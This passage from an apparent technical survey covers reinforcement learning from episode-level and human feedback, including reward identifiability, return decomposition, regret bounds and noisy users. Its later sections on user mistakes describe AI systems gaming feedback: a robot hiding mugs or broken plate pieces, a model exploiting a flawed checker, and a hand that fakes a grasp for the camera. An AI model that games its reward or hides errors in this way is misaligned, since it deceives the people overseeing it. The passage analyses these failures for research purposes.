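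The example house has five links between rooms, and two routes lead from the hall to the study. Suppose the user wants the robot to pass the sofa, and therefore scores the living-room route 1 and the kitchen route 0. Let h be the reward for entering the corridor, k₁ and k₂ the rewards for entering the kitchen and going on to the study, and l₁ and l₂ the same for the living room. If the rewards along a route add up to the user's score, then

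h + k₁ + k₂ = 0
h + l₁ + l₂ = 1.

Two equations are not enough to determine five numbers. One solution sets l₁ to 1 and everything else to 0, so the robot is rewarded only for turning into the living room. Another sets h to 1, k₁ to −1 and the rest to 0, so the robot gains a reward for entering the corridor and loses it in the kitchen. More runs along the same two routes would only repeat these equations.

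Three other trips would determine all the rewards. A trip that starts in the kitchen gives k₂, one that starts in the living room gives l₂, and one that starts in the corridor and goes through the kitchen gives k₁ + k₂. The other rewards follow by subtraction.

This result has limited use. A user who cares only about passing the sofa and reaching the lamp would score these trips 0, 1 and 0, which makes l₂ equal to 1 and every other reward 0. The step rewards are now certain, but they are just the outcome reward assigned to the last link. The turn in the corridor decided the outcome and still gets no reward. To give it credit, the robot has to work out what the turn leads to, which is what a value function does.

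#### How much stays open in general

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even a learner that knows the exact total of every possible episode can determine the step rewards only up to potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0 at the start. It also learns nothing about moves that no episode can contain. In the house, the corridor, kitchen and living room can each have any potential, and these three free numbers account for the difference between the five unknowns and the two equations. Raising the corridor's potential from 0 to 1 turns the solution with l₁ = 1 into the one with h = 1 and k₁ = −1.

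Shaping never changes which policy is best, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the house stays the same. But suppose builders add a door from the hall to the living room, and the robot assumes that using the new door earns 0. If it has learned l₁ = 1, the new route skips the rewarded turn and earns nothing, so the robot keeps using the corridor. If it has learned l₂ = 1, the new route earns 1, as the user would want. No episode from before the door was added could have shown which reward was right.

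Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards inferred from Q-values, which are predictions of the total reward after an action. If rewards may depend on where an action leads, the inferred reward can take any value wherever an action has different effects in the new environment.

Questions about parts of an episode help much more. With unlimited comparisons between parts, down to single moves, a learner can determine the reward of every possible move. This assumes that people's mistakes follow a known pattern, with more errors when two parts are nearly equal in value. FETA's question about one action is a small step in this direction.

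### Return decomposition

*Return decomposition* splits an episode's total reward, called its *return*, into rewards for individual steps. The totals don't determine the split, so every such method needs an additional assumption.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use least-squares regression. For each episode k, they count how often the agent took each action in each place and put the counts in a vector dₖ. They then choose the rewards r that minimise

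Σₖ (dₖ · r − Rₖ)² + λ‖r‖²,

where Rₖ is the episode's return. If D is the matrix whose rows are the count vectors, the solution is r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹DᵀR. The term with λ makes this solution unique. When λ is small and many rewards fit the totals, it selects those with the smallest sum of squares. It therefore assumes that rewards are small and evenly spread, which the user never told the robot.

*RUDDER* makes a different assumption. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network with a memory, called an LSTM, to predict the return after every step of an episode. The reward for step t is the change in the prediction,

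rₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is the prediction after step t and the prediction before the episode counts as 0. If the robot has used both routes equally often, the prediction is 0.5 once it enters the corridor. It then rises to 1 in the living room or falls to 0 in the kitchen.

Every row of this table gives the kitchen route a total of 0 and the living-room route a total of 1:

| How to split the return | Enter corridor | Enter kitchen | Kitchen to study | Enter living room | Living room to study |
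|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit only the right turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit the corridor, penalise the kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit only the last link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Least squares | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| RUDDER | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two more options. One spreads the return evenly over all steps, which assumes they all mattered equally. The other fits the return to a random selection of steps, which makes the regression easier but less accurate.

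#### What RUDDER gains and what it needs

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same as long as the step rewards add up to the original return in every episode. RUDDER ensures this by adding any remaining prediction error at the end of the episode. They also prove that with perfect predictions, no step changes the reward the robot should expect later. The robot can then judge an action by its average immediate reward, without waiting for the rest of the episode.

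The method assumes that the network can identify from completed episodes which events changed the outcome. If its prediction drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 for no reason, the robot receives a reward of 0.1 for whatever it was doing at the time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues chose an LSTM because it can carry its estimate forward until something important happens, whereas a network without memory must make a new estimate at each step.

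A network that predicts success from later evidence can also miss the earlier actions that caused it. If the last image shows a neatly folded shirt, the network can predict success from that image without using the movements that folded it. RUDDER therefore trains the network mainly on the changes between one step and the next.

RUDDER learned far faster than the methods it was compared with on three artificial tasks with long delays. The difference was smaller on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than the same algorithm without return decomposition on 32 and slower on 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23, with the clearest gains on games where the reward comes long after the action.

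RECAP's advantage is also a change in a prediction, apart from its time penalty. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that using the exact advantages of any policy as a robot's step rewards leaves the best policy the same as under the original reward.

Using the predictions themselves as rewards carries no such guarantee. If a robot received its predicted chance of success as a reward after every move, it could increase its total reward by taking detours.

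### Learning to act well without the step rewards

A robot that can identify good whole routes doesn't need to determine the reward for each step. Theorists measure its progress by its *regret*, the sum over all episodes of the gap between the best policy's expected result and the robot's. If the regret after K episodes grows in proportion to √K, the average gap per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

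Efroni and colleagues bound the regret of a robot that has a complete map and receives the total reward, exact or noisy, after each episode. With S places, A actions in each and H steps per episode, the regret over K episodes is at most about S·A·H·√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm selects routes whose estimated totals are high or uncertain. Finding the best such route is computationally hard, so they also give a faster randomised algorithm with a larger regret bound.

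Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, come closer to a real user, who only answers yes or no. They assume that the probability of a "yes" after a trajectory τ is

P(yes | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ(τ))).

Here φ(τ) is a known list of the trajectory's features, such as the rooms it passed through, and w is a list of unknown weights. Under this assumption, the regret again grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The other factors are polynomial in the numbers of places, actions, steps and features, except one, κ.

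κ measures how little the answers depend on the robot's behaviour. It is the inverse of the curve's slope at the flattest point that the model allows. The inverse slope is 4 where the robot succeeds half the time, 11 at 90% success and about 100 at 99%. It is just as large at 10% and 1%. One-sided answers therefore make the bound worse, and κ can grow exponentially with the size of the weights.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this exponential cost, but that asking about parts of an episode reduces it. If an episode has H steps, each with a reward of at most r, and the user answers yes or no after each of m equal parts, the regret contains the factor

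exp(H·r / 2m).

If H·r is 12, this factor is about 403 with one answer per episode, 20 with two and 4.5 with four. So if a long task almost always ends in a "no", the robot should ask separately whether it found the cup and whether it put the cup in the sink. When users give a numerical total, splitting it helps little. Numerical answers don't become one-sided, so Du and colleagues' best regret bound for them doesn't depend on m.

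Both papers treat places and actions as entries in a table. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis of partial totals to environments too large for a table, if the learner can describe them with suitable features.

### What the recordings have to cover

A robot may also have to learn from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything new. Jia and colleagues show that if the recordings cover the right moves, learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, apart from polynomial factors in H, the number of steps in an attempt.

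Their method fits step rewards to the totals by least squares, then hands them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. If the total is between 0 and 1, the fitted rewards misjudge the average total of a new policy by at most about

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of recordings, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For each place and action, there is a ratio of how often the new policy would take that action there to how often the recordings contain it. The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest of these ratios.

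Every move the new policy makes has to appear reasonably often in the recordings, but the complete route doesn't. Suppose the new policy always turns into the living room. If the old policy did so 45% of the time, C is 2.2. If it chose the kitchen 94.5% of the time and the living room the other 5.5%, C is 18. For a route that needs three such unlikely turns in a row, C is about 6,000. If the old policy never turned into the living room, C is infinite, and even ten thousand failed trips to the kitchen wouldn't show whether the living room was the right choice.

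#### Why errors that cancel do little harm

It is surprising that covering single moves is enough, because the fitted step rewards can be badly wrong and still match the episode totals if their errors cancel. For example, suppose a lobby has a front and a back entrance, and a north and a south exit. The fitted reward is too high by 1 for entering at the front and too low by 1 for leaving by the north exit. If everybody who entered at the front left by the north exit, and nobody else did, every total would still fit, so the errors would go undetected.

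But a policy that chooses its exit regardless of its entrance will sometimes go from the front entrance to the south exit. The fitted total for that route is too high by 1, so the regression must correct it. Only errors that cancel on every combination of entrance and exit can remain, for example if the estimates for both entrances are too high by 1 and those for both exits are too low by 1. These errors also cancel on any new route through the lobby.

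The argument fails if the policy remembers how it reached the current room. Jia and colleagues note that when the state includes the whole history, as it does for language models, covering single moves amounts to covering complete trajectories. Suppose a route has six decisions with four options each, the next room depends only on the latest choice, and the recorded robot chose at random. On average, a particular move from a particular room appears in at least one in 16 recordings, while a particular complete route appears in only one in 4,096. The navigation policies in the earlier sections choose actions from everything the agent has seen, so they are closer to the case where complete routes must be covered.

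#### The price of one label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate the size of the polynomial factor. If each step can earn up to 1 and the coverage is good, learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of H⁴/ε² recordings. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Having a label for every step would reduce the number of recordings needed by a factor of H, which is 6 for a typical route on the R2R graph and 56 for a typical route in R2R-CE.

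The hardest case considered has only two actions, both with fixed results. The extra difficulty therefore comes from compressing H rewards into one number, not from exploration or chance.

### When outcomes cost exponentially more

A robot that can still choose what to try has some control over its coverage. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that such a robot can find a policy within ε of the best in a number of episodes proportional to H³/ε². The bound also contains a coverage coefficient, but this one describes the environment, measuring how well the best possible set of recordings could cover all the policies at once.

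A robot that simply acts on its fitted rewards can get stuck on a worse action. Chen and colleagues give an example with two moves. The first always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A robot that has only tried B has seen totals of 0.39. Those totals equally fit a reward of 0 for the first move, followed by 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. If the regression produces these rewards, the robot has no reason to try A, so it never sees a total that would reveal the mistake. It loses only 0.01 per episode but never improves. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and the value function together, favoring combinations that predict a high total. The true rewards predict a total of 0.40 with A, so the robot tries it.

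Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. The robot has to find a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions. Its first reward rises as its choice gets closer to the hidden direction, and its second reward falls by the same amount. Either reward by itself would guide the robot, which could then learn in about d²/ε² episodes. But the changes cancel in the total, which stays at two-thirds until the choice is nearly right. A robot that sees only the total has to try one direction after another, and with 100 dimensions the problem can include about 600 million directions.

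Household rewards are unlikely to cancel so neatly, but Ren and Xie describe a more realistic obstacle, a task that succeeds only if every step is right. It is like a lock with H switches that the robot sets at random. Each setting of each switch appears in half of the recordings, so the data cover single moves very well. But only one recording in 2^H ends in success, and the failures all look alike. Ren and Xie prove that any algorithm may need on the order of 2^H recordings, which is 64 for six switches and about a million for twenty.

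Random recordings wouldn't be much more useful if the robot could see whether it had set each switch correctly. "Everything right so far" would then be a separate state, and the recordings would rarely include it in the later steps, so poor coverage would become the problem. Finding a room is usually easier than opening such a lock because a robot that takes a wrong turn can go back.

All these guarantees assume that the robot records what it saw and did. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) prove in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* that if a learner receives only the total reward, without a record of the states and actions behind it, its regret must grow exponentially with H in the worst case. The robot can keep this record without any effort from the user, and needs it to learn from a single answer per episode.

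### Waiting for the first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is 1%, the average is 100 attempts, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 all fail.

Long tasks can easily have very low success rates. Suppose a robot gets each step right 90% of the time and can't undo a mistake. It completes a six-step task in 53% of attempts but a 56-step task in only 0.27%, or about once in 365 attempts. A user who set the longer task five times a day would wait, on average, more than two months for the first success.

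Until the first success, every answer is "failed". RUDDER's network learns to predict 0 at every step, so no step receives any reward, and SVM has no successes to compare with the failures. Efroni and colleagues note that when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H.

Learning stays slow after the first success. It takes about 2,300 attempts with each policy to reliably distinguish a 1% success rate from a 2% success rate. RECAP and DGAC avoid this stage by starting from demonstrations.

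### A few hundred episodes in one house

A household that sets five errands a day gives its robot about 300 answers in two months. For a robot that knows the map of an average R2R building (S = 117 and A = 4), Efroni and colleagues' bound limits the average loss per episode over K episodes to about 468/√K times the largest possible loss. At K = 300, the bound is 27 times the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. It falls below the largest possible loss only after about 219,000 episodes, which would take this household 120 years.

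Jia and colleagues' bound is no more helpful at this scale. With six steps, a coverage coefficient of 16 and 300 recordings, it allows an error of about 3.4 in a total that can't exceed 1, even with its logarithmic factor left out. It does suggest planning in fewer, larger steps, because the number of recordings it requires grows with the cube of the number of steps. If coverage is equally good, it requires about 800 times fewer recordings for a robot that plans a route as six moves between rooms than for one that plans it as 56 small movements.

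Despite these figures, 300 answers can still be useful. The bounds cover the worst possible rewards and assume a learner that starts with no information about houses. A pretrained policy already makes most decisions correctly, so the user's answers are needed only to correct the few it gets wrong.

How many decisions a learner can evaluate from outcomes alone depends on how much each decision affects the outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner with only outcome labels can detect a wrong step only if it changes how often episodes succeed. In the portafilter example, straight grasps led to success 90% of the time and tilted ones 40%, so about ten attempts with each would usually reveal the difference. If the rates were 90% and 88%, it would take about 3,800 attempts with each.

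If all 300 episodes contained the same choice and the robot took each option half the time, the outcomes would be enough to reliably detect a difference in success rate of about 16 percentage points. If the episodes were split among ten unrelated choices, with 30 for each, the difference would have to be about 45 points. A household robot is therefore likely to learn from outcomes which door is usually locked, but not which of two good routes is slightly better.

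The theorems leave out much of what would determine results in practice. Most of them cover a single task with fixed rewards, but a household robot gets a different goal with each new instruction. Feedback on a lamp task helps with a faucet task only if the policy generalizes from one to the other, and none of these bounds measures this generalization. The theorems also generally assume that feedback is correct on average and that observations contain everything relevant.

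A user's wishes may also change, for example when a baby is asleep in the living room. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) allows the cost of each step to change arbitrarily between episodes, while the robot is still told only the total for each episode. It proves that the regret of any algorithm can be as large as about H²·√(S·A·K) in this setting. The average regret per episode still shrinks as episodes accumulate, but regret is measured against the best single policy for the whole period, which would have to treat the living room the same way whether or not the baby was asleep.

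## What real users' answers contain and leave out

The bounds on learning from outcomes assume feedback that is correct on average, and most of the navigation systems learned from a program that always replied. People make mistakes, answer late or not at all, and often see only part of what the robot did. The most detailed evidence about learning from people's answers comes from a computer game whose players could watch the agent the whole time.

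### Feedback from the players of a game

In CerealBar, two players collect sets of matching cards in a 3D landscape. The leader writes instructions, and the follower, who sees only what lies ahead, carries them out. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) used a trained agent as the follower. The human leader could signal approval or disapproval at any time while the agent moved, and could also abort an attempt that was going badly, which counted as disapproval.

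The system has to match each signal to an action. People need time to react, so it moves every signal back by 0.2 seconds and assigns it to the action under way at that moment. The reward for action i is

rᵢ = sgn Σ { fⱼ : tᵢ < uⱼ − 0.2 ≤ tᵢ₊₁ },

where tᵢ is the time the action began, uⱼ is the time of signal j, and fⱼ is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. If one action starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.6, a signal at 10.7 seconds counts for the first.

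About 63% of actions received a reward in this way. Players may wait to see where a turn leads before they judge it, so when an action had no reward, Suhr and Artzi copied the reward from the next action that had one, up to eight steps later. This raised the share to 82%. They checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong, with or without this step.

The agent then learns from each action separately, ignoring its later consequences. The update is

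c · r · ∇ log π(a), with c = min(1, π(a) / π_old(a)),

where π_old is the policy that took the action. This is REINFORCE with a reward for each action and an extra factor c. As a disapproved action becomes less probable, c shrinks and the push against it fades. R2A's weights have a similar effect after a failure.

The agent began with 8,790 instructions from games between people, then went through 11 rounds of play and retraining, covering 46,573 instructions. The share of instructions it carried out correctly, as judged by other people, rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. Some of this gain came from players learning how to instruct it. When Suhr and Artzi retested the first agent alongside the last, without telling players which was which, the scores were 70.4% and 83.6%, so the agent itself had improved by about 13 points.

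In a second experiment, an agent that learned from its own games and the players' signals was about as accurate as one that received the same number of additional demonstrations, which were games between two people. This comparison covers the three rounds for which there were enough demonstrations. An agent that learned from both approval and disapproval reached 81.0% accuracy in the fourth round, compared with 76.8% for one that learned only from approval.

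Suhr and Artzi also tracked seven kinds of mistake. Six became rarer, but inefficient routes stayed as common as before. Perhaps players don't bother to object to a detour that ends at the right card. If so, people asked to watch every step may still not correct everything a route-length measure would penalize.

CerealBar's players give much more feedback than a user who answers once after an errand. They can send several signals per instruction while they can still see the action they are judging, and they share the agent's score, which gives them a reason to help it improve. A household that set five errands a day would take 25 years to give as many instructions as the players did.

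### Learning from what people do

In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) reversed the roles, so the system writes the instructions and a person follows them. The system has a planned route for the person, which it can compare with the route they take. After each instruction, the person also reports whether they followed it correctly and whether it was grammatical.

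If either answer is "no", the system learns not to write that instruction for that plan. If both are "yes", it learns that the instruction is a good description of the route the person took, even if that wasn't the plan. If the person also carried out the plan, the system learns that the instruction suits the plan. Pairing the instruction with the route taken is relabelling, as in ILIAD, except that here a person walks the route and the system writes the instruction.

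Over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions, the share of tasks that people completed as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. Players' growing experience doesn't explain the gain, because the original system still scored about 45% when Kojima and colleagues tested it again in the last round. A version that ignored the answers to both questions improved task completion by a similar amount, so most of the useful information came from the routes, which players provided without extra effort.

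A complete human route gives far more information than a yes or no, but it still leaves things out. Of 100 faulty instructions sampled from the first round, 8 lacked a necessary detail, compared with 26 of 100 from the last. Because far fewer instructions were faulty by the last round, the share of all instructions with this fault rose only from about 5% to 7%, but every other kind of fault became rarer. Kojima and colleagues suggest that people made up for missing details by exploring. A person who searches for the right card and finds it has completed the task, so the system treats the vague instruction as a good one.

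### How real answers compare with simulated ones

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues compared people's answers with a program's. They showed people two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward from the answers, and the agent trained on that reward. A program that knew the true reward answered the same kind of question for other agents.

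In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, an answer from a person was between half as useful and just as useful as one from the program, depending on the task. On most of the Atari games they tried, people's answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. They suggest three possible reasons: people make mistakes, different people judge differently, and people work at uneven speeds, which can concentrate many of their answers on a narrow range of situations.

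People's answers were sometimes better than the program's. The researchers asked people to prefer clips in which a walking robot stood upright, which helped it learn. In a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, but the game's score did not. Tests with simulated users can therefore underestimate what a robot would learn from people as well as overestimate it.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even the most obvious comparison has a 5% chance of a wrong answer. This assumption limits the penalty for disagreeing with an answer to −ln 0.05, or about 3. Without that limit, one slip on an obvious question could force a large change in the learned reward.

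### What random mistakes cost

Suppose a user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the robot did. Let y be the correct answer, +1 for success and −1 for failure, and let ỹ be the user's answer. On average,

E[ỹ | y] = (1 − e) · y + e · (−y) = (1 − 2e) · y.

The average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2e, which makes it smaller. The individual answers are still +1 or −1, so they vary about as much as before. The random error in an average of n answers falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the robot needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers to learn the same thing.

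| Wrong answers | Remaining signal | Answers needed, compared with a perfect user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

If every answer is correct, 300 answers about one choice can reliably reveal a difference in success rate of about 16 percentage points or more. If one answer in five is wrong, the difference has to be at least about 27 points.

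The table is most accurate for a robot that succeeds half the time. Wrong answers increase the number of answers needed by more when the robot succeeds more often. At 90% success and 10% wrong answers, the robot needs about 2.6 times as many answers as it would if they were all correct, rather than the table's 1.6. In 100 episodes, the user would correctly report 9 of the 10 failures but also report 9 of the 90 successes as failures. Half of the "no" answers would be false, which matters for any method that stores failures or tries to repair them.

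#### Lenient and strict users

A polite user may approve failures more often than they reject successes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models, give the general formula. If the user approves a share ρ⁺ of failures and rejects a share ρ⁻ of successes, the signal shrinks by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which equals 1 − 2e when both shares are e. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what happens to a language model that trains on such rewards. If J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. Their experiments on writing Python programs showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

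The prediction about where learning ends up is less certain. Gupta and Joshi report that, in another study, a language model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. False approvals can also do more harm than false rejections. With J at 0.3, the models in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 14.6 when most errors were false approvals and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

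The formula for J also assumes that the algorithm compares each reward with an average, and without this baseline leniency has a further effect. A user who approves all successes and 40% of failures gives the same answers, on average, as one who answers accurately 60% of the time and says "yes" regardless of the outcome the other 40%. In ATENA, those automatic approvals would have much the same effect as Tent's updates, which use no feedback.

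#### FETA's noise test

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of random mistakes by reversing some of the answers FETA received about single actions. The success rate on REVERIE fell as they reversed more answers. FETA still did better than the unadapted agent when 60% of the answers were right, but did worse at 50%.

FETA gives more weight to answers that contradict the policy, so purely random answers make a confident policy less certain. Even when the policy chooses a correct action with 80% confidence, it becomes less certain of that action if fewer than about 70% of the answers are right. When 60% are right, FETA pushes about three times as hard against a wrong action as against a right one, which may be why it still helps.

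### When people disagree with the simulator

Wang and colleagues also checked whether people would answer FETA's questions the way their program does. Three annotators judged 30 actions each, 90 in all, after seeing the instruction and the images from the whole route. They agreed with the program on 71 actions (78.9%), approving 36 of the 44 it approved and rejecting 35 of the 46 it rejected.

The program judges a move only by the distance to the goal, while the annotators could also use the instruction. A person could rightly reject the turn into the kitchen in the example house, or approve a detour that the instruction requires, and the program would disagree in both cases. The 21% disagreement rate therefore doesn't establish how often people are wrong. If they were wrong 21% of the time, FETA would need about three times as many answers.

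Each annotator judged different actions, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree. If two people regularly gave the same answer and the program gave the other, the program would probably be at fault. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the program, the questions would be ambiguous or the annotators careless. With only 90 actions, the true rate of agreement between annotators and the program could be anywhere from about 70% to 87%.

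CerealBar's 7% error rate is closer to a real measure of mistakes, because the researchers compared the rewards with their own judgement of each action. If those errors were random, they would raise the number of answers needed by only about a third. Neither figure applies directly to a household user, who knows the house better than an annotator but may not have watched the robot.

### Mistakes the robot can learn to cause

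The calculation for random mistakes fails if the user's mistakes depend on what the robot did. Suppose a robot has to move dirty mugs from a table to the dishwasher and succeeds in 70% of its attempts. Occasionally it shuts a mug in a cupboard instead. The user sees a clear table and always says "succeeded".

If the robot uses the cupboard in 5% of attempts at first, at most 5% of the answers are wrong. But the user says "yes" every time the robot uses the cupboard and only 70% of the time it uses the dishwasher, so training makes the robot use the cupboard more often, until nearly every answer is wrong. Collecting more answers doesn't correct the mistake, because every false "yes" makes the robot more likely to use the cupboard again.

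A user who got 30% of answers wrong at random would do less damage, despite making six times as many mistakes at the start. That user would approve the dishwasher 58% of the time and the cupboard 30% of the time, so the robot would still learn to prefer the dishwasher.

Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment with the same result. A language model was trained on arithmetic using a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no mistakes. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

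This suggests occasional inspections can be enough. If the user checked the cupboard after more than 30% of attempts, hiding a mug would earn approval less than 70% of the time, and the dishwasher would be the better choice. Inspections have to be more frequent while the robot is unskilled. If it succeeded with the dishwasher only 20% of the time, the user would have to check the cupboard after more than 80% of attempts.

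### What a user cannot see

People watching a robot can also reward behavior that only looks successful. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about Christiano and colleagues' work, describes a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it merely appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

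A user who comes home to a finished errand sees even less. The robot may have dragged a chair across the floor and left a scratch under the rug, or taken a short cut through a bedroom where somebody was asleep. If the result looks the same as after a careful trip, the user has no reason to answer differently. Outcome feedback will favour the careless method if it also reaches the goal more reliably.

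Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their user compares two attempts and picks the one that seems better, but sees only part of each. Let G be the true value of an attempt, and G_obs the value the user would expect from what they saw. Training on the user's choices maximises the average of G_obs instead of G. For each attempt, the user's error is one of the following:

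- **Overestimation:** E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- **Underestimation:** E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces a policy that is best by G_obs but not by G, the policy has at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to the user than the truly best policy does, and the user overestimates it more on average. In *overjustification*, the user underestimates the policy less, but it achieves less because it puts effort into making its work visible. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the user.

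One of their examples is a software assistant that can hide error messages. Similarly, a robot that breaks a plate while tidying could push the pieces under a cupboard instead of leaving them on the floor. Suppose the user values an intact plate at 0, visible pieces at −4 and hidden pieces at −6. A user who sees no pieces, but suspects with probability q that some are hidden, expects a value of −6q. Hiding the pieces therefore looks better to the user than leaving them visible when q is below two-thirds, although it is worse.

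Too much suspicion from users causes overjustification. If a user assumes that a robot has done nothing unless they see it working, the robot may earn more approval by carrying every dish past them on its way to the cupboard. This takes longer, but it stops the user from underestimating the robot.

#### What more answers cannot settle

Knowing exactly what the user saw and believed would help, but it may not be enough to determine the true value of each kind of attempt. Suppose two kinds look identical to the user, who considers them equally likely. If the user's answers imply an average value of 0.5, the true values could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited answers can't resolve this ambiguity unless other situations reveal the individual values.

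This is more serious than the ambiguity in step rewards, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The user would give the same answers under a set of values that makes the careful trip best and under another that makes the careless trip best.

Lang and colleagues used simulated users in four small examples to test a learner that accounts for the user's limited view. In three, it found the best policy and ordinary training didn't. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the learner still hid the error messages. They also suggest letting people question the system about what happened, and combining easy, partial judgements with a few more laborious ones based on the full record. For a robot, the full record could be its own video, though having to watch it would take away most of the convenience of answering once.

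### What silence means

A user who doesn't answer may be satisfied, busy or out of the house. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning from Interventions* how a robot can learn from silence when a supervisor is watching and can take control. They assume that the supervisor leaves the robot alone while it is doing well enough and takes over as soon as it isn't.

Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, with three kinds of constraint:

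- While the supervisor does nothing, the cost of the robot's actions should be at most a threshold B.
- Just before the supervisor takes over, the cost should be above B.
- While the supervisor is in control, each action they choose should cost less than the alternatives.

The robot then always takes the action with the lowest cost. The first constraint doesn't require the robot's action to be the best one, so the robot can keep a driving style different from the supervisor's if nobody objects.

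Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) tested EIL on a miniature car in *Expert Intervention Learning*, a longer version of the paper. The car learned to take a corner without a collision after 311 samples of human control. A method that learned only from the takeovers needed 223, but its final steering was much jerkier. Takeovers consist mostly of sudden corrections, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the supervisor had accepted by not intervening.

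The supervisor's habits also affected learning. In simulation, a supervisor who rarely intervened gave the car too little information, while one who intervened constantly kept it from making the mistakes it needed to learn from. In a racing game, the simulated supervisor often judged similar situations differently, and the car stopped improving early.

#### Silence when nobody is watching

Spencer and colleagues can treat silence as approval because their supervisor is always present. Suppose a household robot succeeds in 70% of its errands, and its user comments on 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes. If the robot counts only the errands that received a comment, it will estimate its success rate at about 37%.

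Treating silence as a "yes" works better here. Every success then counts as a success, and only 20% of failures do, so J is 0.8. But if the user is out half the time and never comments on those errands, 60% of failures count as successes and J falls to 0.4. A robot that recorded whether the user was there could treat silence as likely approval only when the user was present.

Ignoring silence does less harm if the user's habits depend only on the outcome. Failures are then overrepresented to the same degree for every choice the robot makes, so the better choice still looks better. This is no longer true if the user notices failures more easily in some places. Suppose the robot can leave parcels in the kitchen or the garage:

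| | Kitchen | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Successes the user comments on | 20% | 20% |
| Failures the user comments on | 80% | 10% |
| Success rate among the comments | 50% | 75% |

The kitchen is the better place, but the user rarely notices what goes wrong in the garage, so their comments make it look much better than the kitchen. More comments of the same kind would increase the robot's confidence in the wrong answer.

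The robot could correct this by weighting each comment by one divided by the chance that the user would make it. A reported failure in the garage would then count ten times. But the robot can't estimate those chances from comments alone, because an unreported failure and an unreported success look the same in the record. It could estimate them by occasionally choosing an errand at random and asking the user to check the result. ATENA, R2A and FETA instead choose their questions based on the policy's uncertainty, so the answers they collect aren't a random sample of errands.

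A robot also learns less when users' comments are mostly complaints. R2A, for example, benefits more from stored successes than from stored failures. If a user commented only when something went wrong, R2A would have few successes to store, even if the robot succeeded most of the time.
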